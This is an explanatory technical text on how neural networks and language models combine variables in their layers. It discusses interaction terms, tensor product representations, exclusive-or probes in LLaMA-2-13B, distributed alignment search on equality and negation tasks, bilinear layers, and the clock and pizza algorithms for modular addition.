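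Angles need a few more. Some language models arrange the months in a circle, and on an evenly spaced circle each month is 30 degrees from the next. Two angles $\theta$ and $\varphi$ have four products: $\cos\theta\cos\varphi$, $\sin\theta\sin\varphi$, $\sin\theta\cos\varphi$ and $\cos\theta\sin\varphi$. The angle of the answer uses only two combinations of them:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi, \qquad \sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi.$$

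The other two combinations give the difference between the angles, which this task doesn't need.

With one neuron per answer, the single-variable parts are zero, because every answer is equally common for any given $a$ and for any given $b$.

A joint subspace that carries over both variables exactly must contain every difference between two of the layer's vectors, so it needs at least as many dimensions as the last column lists. The 16 dimensions that Grant and colleagues often used would be enough for every row but the last. A smaller subspace can still give the right outputs if some of the directions don't affect the downstream computation.

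### Dimension and size

How far a layer is from additive does not determine how many dimensions its interaction needs. Let $a$ and $b$ be +1 or −1, and let the layer hold $(a, b, c\,ab)$. The interaction accounts for a third of the variation when $c$ is 1 and 98% when $c$ is 10, but it takes up one dimension in both cases. In a 12-by-12 table with a separate direction for every pair, the interaction takes up 121 dimensions even if it accounts for only 1% of the variation.

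Trager and colleagues measured the length of the interaction term in the vectors that a text model assigns to 49 two-word phrases, made by pairing seven words of one kind with seven of another. The term was longest for pairs with a strong meaning of their own in context. Its length indicates how far a phrase's vector is from the sum of its parts, but not how many of the 36 possible interaction dimensions the model uses.

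A complicated rule does not need many dimensions. A single neuron can encode an arbitrary table of 144 numbers, one for each combination of month and shift, and the interaction dimension is still at most one.

### When the data rule out an interaction

In some cases the data determine whether a trained network's last layer needs an interaction term. Suppose the output $y$ is an illness, $a$ and $b$ are two symptoms, and the symptoms are independent among patients with the same illness. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two illnesses is then

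$$\frac{P(y\mid a,b)}{P(y'\mid a,b)} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y')}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a\mid y')}\cdot\frac{P(b\mid y)}{P(b\mid y')}.$$

No factor contains both symptoms, so the logarithm of the ratio is additive in them. In the last layer, that logarithm equals $h\cdot\big(v(y)-v(y')\big)$, so the interaction term $\gamma$ must be perpendicular to $v(y)-v(y')$. If these differences between output vectors span the layer's whole space, $\gamma$ must be zero.

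Trager and colleagues' theorem covers any number of input and output variables. It shows that a conditional independence holds in the network's probabilities exactly when a corresponding set of inner products is zero. If two input variables are independent only once a third is known, the vectors form a parallelogram at each value of the third variable, but these parallelograms need not be parallel.

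Trager and colleagues trained small transformers, and the results matched the theorem. But when each input variable had its own token, the networks were roughly additive even before training, which makes the agreement less impressive. The researchers therefore also shuffled the 100 input pairs so that the tokens no longer matched the two independent variables. With shuffled pairs, the networks had no additive structure in those variables before training but developed it during training.

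The theorem covers only the last layer because the proof requires $h$ to enter the log-probability through an inner product. Earlier layers are followed by nonlinear steps, which can create an interaction from additive vectors. Independence in the data therefore doesn't determine whether those layers are additive.

### Tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a general way to store combinations in a network. It assigns a vector to each filler, such as the digit 3, and to each role, such as "numerator". As *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the tensor product of the two vectors is a matrix that encodes "3 in the role of numerator". Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the filler vector's $i$-th number times the role vector's $j$-th. A structure with several parts is represented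 by the sum of such matrices. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, so that each filler can be recovered from the sum.

Now let the values of $a$ be the fillers and the values of $b$ the roles, with vectors $f_a$ and $r_b$. The interaction term is

$$\gamma(a,b) = (f_a - \bar f)\otimes(r_b - \bar r),$$

where the bars mark averages. Its dimension is the product of the dimensions that the two brackets span. If all 12 fillers are linearly independent, and all 12 roles too, every pair gets its own direction and the interaction dimension is 11 × 11 = 121. If each variable lies on a line instead, the dimension is 1 × 1, as for the product of two numbers. On circles it is 2 × 2, which gives the four products of sines and cosines. A network can thus reduce the cost of a combination by using more compact vectors for the variables.

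The same scheme can also represent two quantities separately. It represents the fraction 3/4 as the sum of two matrices, one for "3 in the role of numerator" and one for "4 in the role of denominator". Each digit interacts with its role, but the layer is additive in the two digits. Because the roles are linearly independent, a researcher can change either digit without changing the other.

The required dimension grows quickly when structures are nested, because each level of nesting multiplies it. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites an estimate by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that five levels of nesting would require about $10^7$ nodes.

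Keeping only some combinations of the matrix's entries saves dimensions. The elementwise product keeps the diagonal, so two vectors of $N$ numbers give $N$ numbers instead of $N^2$. Circular convolution also gives $N$ numbers, by adding the entries along each diagonal and wrapping around at the edge. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) compares how well these methods and the full tensor product approximate the way trained recurrent networks encode sequences of digits. Tensor products of 20-number vectors, which have 400 entries, worked well, but both compressed versions failed with vectors of that size. With 60-number vectors, the elementwise product did roughly as well as the tensor product, while circular convolution learned only one of the two role schemes that fitted the network.

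*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes that trained networks generally use linearly transformed tensor products when they perform symbolic tasks. An invertible transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch, leaves the interaction dimension unchanged. A transformation into fewer dimensions can reduce it, so that some pairs no longer have independent directions.

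### Why a network would store combinations

A layer with $a$ and $b$ in separate subspaces already contains all the information about both, so storing their combinations may seem redundant. Neuroscientists have faced the same puzzle in the brain, where many neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that their response to a combination of variables is not the sum of their responses to each variable. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* equates this with an interaction effect in an analysis of variance, which for a single neuron means a nonzero interaction term.

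In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues studied neurons with mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They argued that mixed selectivity increases the number of functions that a later neuron can compute from a weighted sum. They also found that the dimension of the activity collapsed when the monkeys made errors.

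If the vectors for all $n_an_b$ pairs span $n_an_b-1$ dimensions around their mean, a single linear step (a weighted sum plus a constant) can compute any table of answers, including exclusive-or. If the layer is additive, a linear step can compute only additive tables.

The drawback is poor generalization to new pairs. If every pair has an unrelated direction, learning to recognise $a$ for some values of $b$ doesn't help a classifier recognise it for the others. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured both dimensionality and generalization in monkeys that saw one of four images and had to release or keep holding a button. The correct responses and the rewards depended on a hidden context that switched without warning. The four images and two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of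 four in 35 ways. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of linear classifiers over these divisions. To measure generalization, they trained classifiers on some conditions and tested them on others. In the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, they found both high shattering dimensionality and good generalization for several variables at once.

When the interaction term is small, a classifier for one variable can generalize across the other even though exclusive-or is linearly readable. In the layer $(a, b, c\,ab)$, a classifier for $a$ trained only on inputs with $b = 1$ has two training points, $(1, 1, c)$ and $(-1, 1, -c)$, and the direction between them is $(1, 0, c)$. On a new input with $b = -1$, the score along this direction is $1-c^2$ if $a$ is 1 and $c^2-1$ if $a$ is −1. The classifier is right on both when $c$ is below 1 and wrong on both when $c$ is above 1. Exclusive-or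 can be read from the third coordinate for any nonzero $c$, provided there is little noise. The interaction dimension is one for all these values of $c$. It determines which functions a linear step can compute, but generalization depends on how large the interaction is compared with the single-variable parts.

According to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, storing combinations also makes a code more robust to noise, which is a reason to store them even if no linear readout needs them. For example, when the four points $(a, b)$ are scaled to squared length 3, the closest are 2.45 apart. The points $(a, b, ab)$ have the same squared length, but each pair is 2.83 apart, so noise is less likely to turn one into another.

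Learning can also shrink the single-variable parts and leave the interaction. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 376 neurons in two macaques that were learning an exclusive-or rule from scratch. A blue square or a green diamond predicted a reward, and the other two combinations of these colours and shapes did not. Early in learning, linear classifiers could read colour, shape and their exclusive-or from the recordings. By the last stage, accuracy had fallen for colour and shape but not for exclusive-or, and the share of variation along the main direction of activity had risen from 47% to 58%. Wójcik and colleagues also trained artificial networks on the task with a penalty on total activity, and these networks became selective mainly for exclusive-or.

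So the representation lost dimensions as it became less additive, which means that dimension does not always grow with non-additivity. An artificial layer like this retains little of the original variables for a researcher to change separately.

### Exclusive-or directions in language models

For two variables with two values each, $(n_a-1)(n_b-1)$ is 1, and the only possible pattern of interaction is exclusive-or, in which the term has one sign when the values match and the opposite sign when they differ. If a layer has an interaction term in a direction of its own, a probe (a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations) can therefore detect exclusive-or, whatever the network was computing.

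This bears on a puzzling finding in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). Sam Marks set out to refute the claim that language models represent the exclusive-or (XOR) of features even when it has no evident use. He gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements such as "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half began with "Alice" and half with "Bob", and half contained "not". Probes trained on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop detected with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. Marks got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

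The baseline for the exclusive-or probe is 75%, not 50%, because a probe that detects at least one of "Alice" and "not" is right on three of the four combinations. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the exclusive-or probe no longer beat that baseline, though probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" individually. The exclusive-or probe's success on the original model therefore depends on something the model learned.

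Some readers of the post got weaker results with other models. One tested a different model on product reviews and reached over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for exclusive-or, and described the result as low-confidence. Another found that accuracy for exclusive-or in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. Some probes in Marks's control had scored well below 50%, which should not happen when training and test data are properly separated. Marks traced this to his small dataset of about 3,000 statements and reran the probes on 10,000 inputs.

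The most economical explanation offered in the discussion is that the model writes $a$ slightly differently depending on $b$. For instance, an attention head (a component that copies information between words) may help to write both features, and contribute less to each when both are present. Any systematic difference of this kind is an interaction term. Computing a different function of the two features has the same effect. With values 0 and 1,

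$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab,$$

so a layer with separate directions for $a$, $b$ and "$a$ and $b$" also makes exclusive-or readable, without ever having computed it for its own sake.

A model cannot make the exclusive-or of every group of features readable. $N$ two-valued features have $2^N-1$ possible exclusive-ors, counting single features and groups of every size. One reader used a theorem by Forster to show that a layer needs roughly $2^{N/2}$ dimensions to make them all readable. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions per layer, so it could do this for at most 24 independent features. Pairs need far fewer dimensions. Even with a separate direction for each, 100 features and their 4,950 pairwise exclusive-ors would just fit.

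Marks also saw a conflict with practical experience, since probes often work on new kinds of data. If exclusive-or were as prominent as $a$, a probe trained only where $b$ is false would do no better than chance where $b$ is true. This case is the layer $(a, b, c\,ab)$ with $c = 1$. The conflict goes away if $c$ is smaller, and Marks's data suggest that it is. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third most variable directions of the activations, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards.

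*Compressed Computation* (2025) finds the same imbalance in a small network built to study how networks compute "and" for many pairs of inputs. A probe can read both a single input and the exclusive-or of two inputs from the network's groups of neurons, but its weights have a total length of 16.3 for the exclusive-or and 6.8 for the single input. Standard training penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either will tend to use the single input.

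These results all concern what a probe can read from a network, which the network itself may not use. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) finds that probes trained on different datasets can find different directions that classify about equally well, and cautions that a direction that linearly separates two classes does not necessarily give control over the model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a layer stores a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it.

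Suppose a layer of two neurons stores the variables $a$ and $b$ as $h = a\,(1, 0.1) + b\,(1, 0)$. Only $a$ affects the second neuron, so a probe for $a$ reads along $(0, 1)$, which is 84 degrees from the direction that stores $a$. If a researcher tries to increase $a$ by adding $(0, 0.1)$ to the activations, $a$ rises by 1 as intended, but $b$ also falls by 1.

Accurate probes for $a$ and $b$ don't show that a layer is additive. Uselis and colleagues point out that one can generally create an interaction in an additive layer by moving its vectors slightly, without moving any across a classifier's boundary.

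Marks trained probes but did not intervene on the model. For two-valued features, a direct test would replace $h(a,b)$ with $h(a,b) - 2\gamma(a,b)$, which reverses exclusive-or and leaves the mean and each feature's own contribution unchanged. If the outputs stay the same on all the inputs tested, the model does not use the interaction on those inputs, and the interaction need not prevent a researcher from changing $a$ alone. If the outputs change, the model uses the interaction, as in the layer $(a, b, ab)$, where no linear replacement could set one variable by itself.

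## Equality and negation: two logical combinations found in separate subspaces

A probe can find two variables in a layer even if the network never uses them separately, so a researcher has to intervene to test whether it does. Geiger and colleagues did this for two tasks in the paper that introduced DAS (2023, published in conference proceedings in April 2024). Each task combines two true-or-false variables by exclusive-or or its negation, so the variables interact. In both networks they nevertheless found a layer where a rotation separates the two variables almost perfectly. Scores were lower in the other layers they tested, and these differences give some idea of when each network combines its variables.

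### Equality in a hand-built network

One of the tasks is to compare two pairs of objects. The psychologist David Premack described a version of it in 1983, and researchers have since used it to test abstract reasoning in children and animals because it requires judging a relation between relations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), humans and chimpanzees can do it, although chimpanzees and two-year-old children need explicit symbolic help. Researchers have not seen pigeons or other primates succeed.

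A network can solve the task with very little machinery. Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, gives the weights of one that he built by hand. Each object is a vector of two numbers. If the left pair is $w, x$ and the right pair is $y, z$, the eight neurons of the first layer compute

$$\max(0, w-x),\quad \max(0, x-w),\quad \max(0, y-z),\quad \max(0, z-y),$$

with two neurons for each expression. The first four neurons are all zero exactly when the left pair is equal, and the last four when the right pair is equal. The second layer depends only on the sum $L$ of the first four and the sum $R$ of the last four. Its active neurons compute $\max(0, L-R)$, $\max(0, R-L)$, $R$ and $L$, and the output is False when

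$$|L-R| > 0.999999\,(L+R).$$

If exactly one pair is equal, then $L$ or $R$ is zero, so the difference is as large as the sum and the output is False. If both pairs are unequal, the difference is smaller than the sum and the output is True. If both are equal, each side is zero and the output is also True.

In the first layer, a researcher can change one relation by replacing its four neurons. Replacing even a single direction for each relation would be enough, because the next layer uses only the two sums.

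In the second layer, $L$ and $R$ still have a neuron each, but replacing one of these neurons doesn't have the same effect as changing one relation. Suppose that both pairs are equal in the base, so that every neuron in the layer is zero, and that the source has $L = 1$ and $R = 0$. Copying only the neuron for $L$ makes the sum 1 but leaves the neurons for the difference at zero, so the output stays True when it should become False. No other linear replacement works for every base and source, because the output is a weighted sum of this layer followed by a threshold.

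### Equality in trained networks

A trained network might solve the task in some other way. Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three ReLU layers of 16 or 32 neurons on 1.92 million examples, using random vectors as objects. The networks reached 100% accuracy, including on vectors they had not seen. The researchers then used DAS to learn rotations for each proposed algorithm, with 640,000 interventions per algorithm. The table gives the highest IIA from three DAS runs, all on the same trained network for a given size.

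| Neurons per layer | Dimensions per relation | Both relations, layer 1 | Both, layer 2 | Both, layer 3 | Left relation only, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

In layer 1 of the smaller network, two dimensions per relation are enough for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.97, even though the other 12 dimensions keep their values from the base input. With eight dimensions per relation, the two blocks fill the whole layer. Taking each relation from a different source input then replaces all of the base input's values in that layer, and the network still gives the predicted answer almost every time.

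Each relation probably gets the full stated number of dimensions. The original caption mentions half that number, but an appendix uses the halving for a different test, in which a second rotation splits a subspace that DAS has already found. For the negation task, the text also assigns the full number to each variable.

Whole neurons separate the relations much less well. A search over windows of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60 in layer 1. Geiger and colleagues also converted their best rotation into the closest assignment of whole neurons to relations, by repeatedly matching the largest remaining entry of the rotation matrix. This assignment reached 0.73, and an exhaustive search might find a better one.

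DAS can also miss good solutions. A rotation that separates both relations can be used to change just the left one, so the score for the left relation alone should be about equal to the score for both. But with eight dimensions in the smaller network, the score is 0.90 for the left relation alone and 1.00 for both. A low score for a proposed variable may therefore mean only that gradient descent failed to find a good rotation.

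### Where the two relations merge

A perfect score is impossible for the third layer because only a weighted sum and a threshold follow it. But this doesn't explain scores as low as 0.50, since the best rotation for the layer $(a, b, ab)$ still scored 0.69.

A layer that held only the final answer would score exactly 50%. Let the relations be $a$ and $b$ in the base and $a'$ and $b'$ in the source, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer would hold $ab$ for the base and $a'b'$ for the source, but the correct output after replacing the left relation is $a'b$. Changing the signs of both $a$ and $b$ reverses the correct output but leaves the two stored products unchanged, so no method of combining them can do better than a guess. The scores of 0.49 to 0.53 suggest that a rotation finds little in the third layer besides the answer. The layer does contain more, since nonlinear alignment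 maps can still separate the relations there.

Separate subspaces are possible in principle in the second layer, because another nonlinear step follows it. But the scores of 0.51 to 0.67 suggest that these networks had already merged most of the information a rotation could have separated. So the two relations are easiest to change separately right after the network computes them.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 16 neurons per layer and ten random seeds. They measured IIA on interventions not used in the search. One third replaced the left relation, one third the right, and one third both. With orthogonal maps, they found a pattern consistent with the original. They report a substantial drop at the third layer, whereas in the original networks most of the drop was at the second.

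The rerun is useful because the original table reports scores on the data used to train the rotation. Overfitting was unlikely in this experiment, though, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ free parameters, far too few to memorise 640,000 examples, and DAS did no better than chance on small untrained networks.

### Splitting "left equal" into two objects

The relation "left equal" also depends on an interaction between two objects. The subspace for this relation may contain a separate subspace for each object. If it does, the network has not yet compared the objects at that point, and the subspace holds two inputs rather than a single variable for their equality.

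Geiger and colleagues tested this with a second rotation. They kept the first rotation fixed and reserved half the dimensions of its left-equality subspace for the identity of the first object. Replacing that half should have the same effect as replacing the first object in the input. If the base is (A, B, C, C) and the source begins with B, the left pair becomes (B, B) and the answer should change from False to True.

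The IIA was 0.50 or 0.51 in every setting. A direct search for the first object in the whole layer reached at most 0.52 in layer 1 and 0.55 in any layer. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network encodes an abstract equality relation and does not merely store the objects.

The test supports the claim that the network doesn't store the objects separately, but it doesn't show that the subspace holds only a truth value. In Geiger's hand-built network, the four neurons for the left pair depend on the difference $w - x$, which carries much more information about the objects than whether they are equal. The split would fail there too. Adding the same vector to both objects of the source's left pair leaves their difference, and therefore the four neurons, unchanged. But it changes the first object, which can change whether that object equals the base's second one. When it does, no replacement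 within the four neurons can get both cases right.

Trained networks also seem to keep some information about the objects. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through their network, and no two produced the same activation vector. In the input, the closest pairs with the same two relations were about half as far apart as the closest pairs with different relations, and in the first layer they were about a twentieth as far apart. So the layer strongly compresses differences between objects that don't affect the relations, but it doesn't remove them. These measurements cover the whole layer, and the subspace for left equality may contain less of this information.

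### Negation in a language model

The other task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, so that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) introduced a dataset for this task called MoNLI. In each example, the hypothesis replaces one word of the premise with a more general or more specific one. Talking to someone in a taxi entails talking to someone in a car, because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so not playing instruments entails not playing sitars, but people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. About half of the examples contain a negation.

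| | Premise word entails hypothesis word | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| No negation | entails | neutral |
| Negation | neutral | entails |

The algorithm's two variables are negation and lexical entailment, the relation between the premise word and the hypothesis word. The label is "entails" when either the premise word entails the hypothesis word or the sentences contain a negation, but not both (exclusive-or).

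Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers, until it solved the task perfectly. BERT puts a marker token in front of the text, and a classifier computes the answer from that token's vector after the last layer. A rotation across all tokens would have had billions of parameters, so they intervened only on this token's 768 numbers. The ranges below are for subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions per variable.

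| High-level variables | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and lexical entailment | 0.65–0.67 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Lexical entailment only | 0.88–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.88–0.89 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.88–0.93 |

DAS separated negation and lexical entailment perfectly at layer 9, using 256 dimensions for each variable. The closest assignment of whole neurons scored 0.51. Interventions in the 2020 paper had already suggested that BERT follows the algorithm on large subsets of MoNLI, but the DAS result covers the whole task. The table in the DAS paper also lists scores for a search over windows of neurons, but all nine are identical to those in the equality table, so they are probably a copying error.

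These scores are again the best of three runs on training data. That is a more serious weakness here because a rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, while the search for both variables used 24,000 examples. The paper plots accuracy on unseen examples in an appendix but doesn't use it for the table. Sutter and colleagues did not rerun the negation experiment.

The low score at layer 7 seems to come mainly from negation, because lexical entailment alone reaches about 0.9. Suppose that replacing entailment works 90% of the time, and that any replacement involving negation does no better than chance. An equal mix of the three kinds of intervention would then score 63%, close to the observed 65 to 67%. Information about negation may not yet have reached the marker token, or it may be there while later layers still get it from the word "not". The second explanation is possible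 in BERT because the other tokens keep their activations from the base run, and later layers can copy information from them. It would not apply to the equality network, where everything that affects the output passes through the layer under study.

At layer 11, the score for both variables falls to between 0.86 and 0.92, which could mean that BERT has begun to merge them, but lexical entailment alone still scores 0.97 to 1.00. If the marker token held only the finished answer, copying it from a source that differs from the base in negation would always give the wrong output. So lexical entailment is probably still separate, unless the sources in that test usually matched the base in negation, in which case copying the finished answer would be enough. The evidence for merging is therefore weaker than in the equality network. The proof that rules out separate subspaces just before a weighted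 sum and a threshold also doesn't apply here, because a full transformer layer follows layer 11.

### Splitting lexical entailment into two words

Geiger and colleagues repeated the splitting test on the subspace for lexical entailment at layer 9, and this time it succeeded. Half of the subspace was enough to replace the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They conclude that the apparent representation of lexical entailment is a "data structure" containing two word identities. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the entailment score would be perfect even if BERT had not yet compared the words. On this reading, a perfect score for a variable doesn't show that the network has computed it.

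The choice of source sentences allows another explanation. A random new word would often have no clear relation to the base's premise word, as with "car" and "tree", so Geiger and colleagues chose a word more general or more specific than the premise word and built a new pair of sentences around it. Their description suggests, but does not explicitly state, that the new pair keeps the base's premise word.

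Suppose the base has "dog" in the premise and "puppy" in the hypothesis, and the new word is "animal". If the source pairs "dog" with "animal", its lexical relation matches the one the algorithm computes for the base after the exchange. A subspace that held only the relation, and not the individual words, would then pass the test. The scores in the table also fit this explanation, since the identity of one word scores nearly as high as lexical entailment at layer 7. To rule it out, one could pair "animal" with "organism" in the source. An organism need not be an animal, so copying the source's relation would give the wrong answer, while copying the word "animal" would give the right one.

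The description of the equality experiment mentions no such restriction on sources, so part of the difference between 0.50 and 0.98 may come from how the sources were sampled. The appendix describes replacing only the hypothesis word, but the main text refers to the premise word. Either way, the test covers only one of the two words, so the claim that the rest of the subspace holds the other is an inference.

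The split exposed another failure of the search. Half of the 256-dimensional entailment subspace scored 0.98 for word identity, while a direct search for a 128-dimensional subspace in the same layer found one that scored only 0.93. Both searches could have found the better subspace, but the second rotation was restricted to a smaller space.

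## Products and sums: where a layer merges two arguments

In the equality network, a rotation separates the two relations in the first layer but does little better than chance in the second. The nonlinear steps between those layers must have created an interaction term, because weighted sums are linear and a linear map can't create one. Simple algebra shows which interactions each kind of nonlinear step creates.

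### Neurons that multiply

Many current language models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of their input and multiply them. In the simplest version, the neuron has two weight vectors, $w$ and $v$, and its activation is $(w\cdot h)(v\cdot h)$. Suppose its input is additive, $h = m + \alpha(a) + \beta(b)$. Multiplying out gives nine products, of which seven depend on at most one variable. The other two make up the interaction term:

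$$\gamma(a,b) = \big(w\cdot\alpha(a)\big)\big(v\cdot\beta(b)\big) + \big(w\cdot\beta(b)\big)\big(v\cdot\alpha(a)\big).$$

If the weighted sum from $w$ contains only $a$ and the one from $v$ contains only $b$, the second product is zero and the neuron multiplies one variable's contribution by the other's. If both sums contain both variables, the neuron usually creates an interaction, but the two products can cancel. For example, with $h = (a, b)$, a neuron that multiplies $a+b$ by $a-b$ computes $a^2 - b^2$, which is additive.

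The formula for an answer doesn't determine whether a network multiplies or adds to get it. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) tests this on a transformer trained to compute $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113, which could either square each number and subtract, or multiply $a+b$ by $a-b$. The researchers looked for all four possible intermediate variables with ordinary probes and with circuit probing, which searches the weights for a small part of the network that computes a proposed variable. In the output of the attention block, every method found $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with near-perfect accuracy and failed to find $a+b$ or $a-b$. The network therefore forms one variable from each number before it combines them. A causal test confirmed that the network uses the circuits for these variables, but probing accuracy alone wouldn't show that the variables have separate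 subspaces.

A ReLU neuron creates an interaction between two variables, without multiplying them, whenever its input depends on both and is negative for some pairs of values and positive for others. In the small exclusive-or network, the input to $\max(0, a+b)$ is never negative, so that neuron stays additive. The input to $\max(0, a+b-1)$ runs from −1 to 1, so that neuron creates the interaction needed for the output.

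An attention head can bring two arguments to one token with or without merging them. The head adds up vectors from earlier tokens, each multiplied by an attention weight. If the weights are the same for every input, this step is linear and doesn't merge the arguments. But the weights come from products of vectors at different tokens, so the weight on one argument's token can depend on the other argument. When it does, the head's output contains an interaction term. Transformers also rescale each vector by its length before each block, which can add a small interaction because the length depends on both variables.

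### Reading the interaction from the weights

In a bilinear layer, every neuron is the plain product $(w\cdot h)(v\cdot h)$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use such layers in place of the usual multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of neurons in each layer of a transformer. Swapping $w$ and $v$ doesn't change the product, so a symmetric matrix describes each neuron completely:

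$$(w\cdot h)(v\cdot h) = h^{\top}Q\,h, \qquad Q = \tfrac12\big(wv^{\top} + vw^{\top}\big).$$

For an output direction that combines several neurons, $Q$ is the weighted sum of their matrices. The interaction term along that direction is $2\,\alpha(a)^{\top}Q\,\beta(b)$. The output is additive exactly when this term is zero for every pair of values and every output direction. A researcher who knows the directions of the two variables can therefore calculate from the weights alone whether the layer merges them.

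Pearce and colleagues go on to split $Q$ into eigenvectors, which makes the output a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i \lambda_i (v_i\cdot h)^2$. This is useful for finding the few directions that matter, but those directions need not be the variables. For the product of two neurons $a$ and $b$, the split is

$$ab = \tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2.$$

Each eigenvector mixes the variables equally, although each variable has a neuron of its own. Replacing the component along one eigenvector would change both.

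The same pattern appears in a six-layer language model that Pearce and colleagues trained on simple stories, in a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not". The sentiment and negation features interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so the circuit needs both, like a logical "and". Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel, while adding a negation strongly activates the positive one. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activation of the circuit's output feature. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but across the output features of three models, an approximation with a single eigenvector reached an average correlation of about 0.65, so interactions that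 involve few directions seem to be common.

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the gated layers in widely used models. Gated layers pass one of the two weighted sums through a nonlinear function before multiplying, so the exact interaction depends on both the weights and which part of the nonlinear function the inputs fall in.

### Addition as a product of waves

Networks may also need to multiply in order to add. If a layer stores $a$ and $b$ as lengths along two directions, a weighted sum is enough to compute $a+b$. But many networks store a number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, where $\omega$ is the angle the point moves when $a$ increases by 1. As with the month angles, each coordinate of the point for $a+b$ then combines products of a factor that depends on $a$ and a factor that depends on $b$. For the cosine, $\cos\omega(a+b) =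 \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$.

On a circle of 12 months, if $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 6, the cosine for the sum is 1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, so the two-by-two test gives 4. Over the full circle, neither variable has any effect on average, and all the variation in the answer's position comes from the interaction, as with exclusive-or. On a circle with only two positions, the sines are zero and the identity reduces to $(-1)^{a+b} = (-1)^a(-1)^b$, which is exclusive-or because the sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd.

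Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in small transformers that they had trained on modular addition. The networks convert addition into rotation about a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) lays out the steps: the attention and MLP layers form the cosine and sine of $\omega(a+b)$ for a few frequencies $\omega$, and the output weights then score each candidate answer $c$ with

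$$\cos\omega(a+b-c) = \cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c.$$

The score is 1 at the right answer. With a single wave that completes one cycle over 113 candidates, the neighbouring answers score 0.998, so the network needs other frequencies to tell them apart. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derives the weights of a simple network analytically. That network's waves have all the frequencies that the modulus allows, and their phases make them reinforce one another at the right answer.

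Later work has revised this account in two ways. Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, now called the "clock", isn't the only one that such networks learn. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises the findings of Zhong and colleagues, who identified an alternative called the "pizza" and showed that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. The difference matters for separating the arguments. In the pizza algorithm, the network first averages the two numbers' vectors, which lie on the same circle. For angles $\theta$ and $\varphi$, the sum of the two points is

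$$2\cos\frac{\theta-\varphi}{2}\;\Big(\cos\frac{\theta+\varphi}{2},\; \sin\frac{\theta+\varphi}{2}\Big).$$

This layer is additive in the two points, but a researcher can't change either number alone. Both contributions occupy the same space, and swapping the two numbers leaves the vector unchanged, as with the neuron that held $a+b$ in the exclusive-or network.

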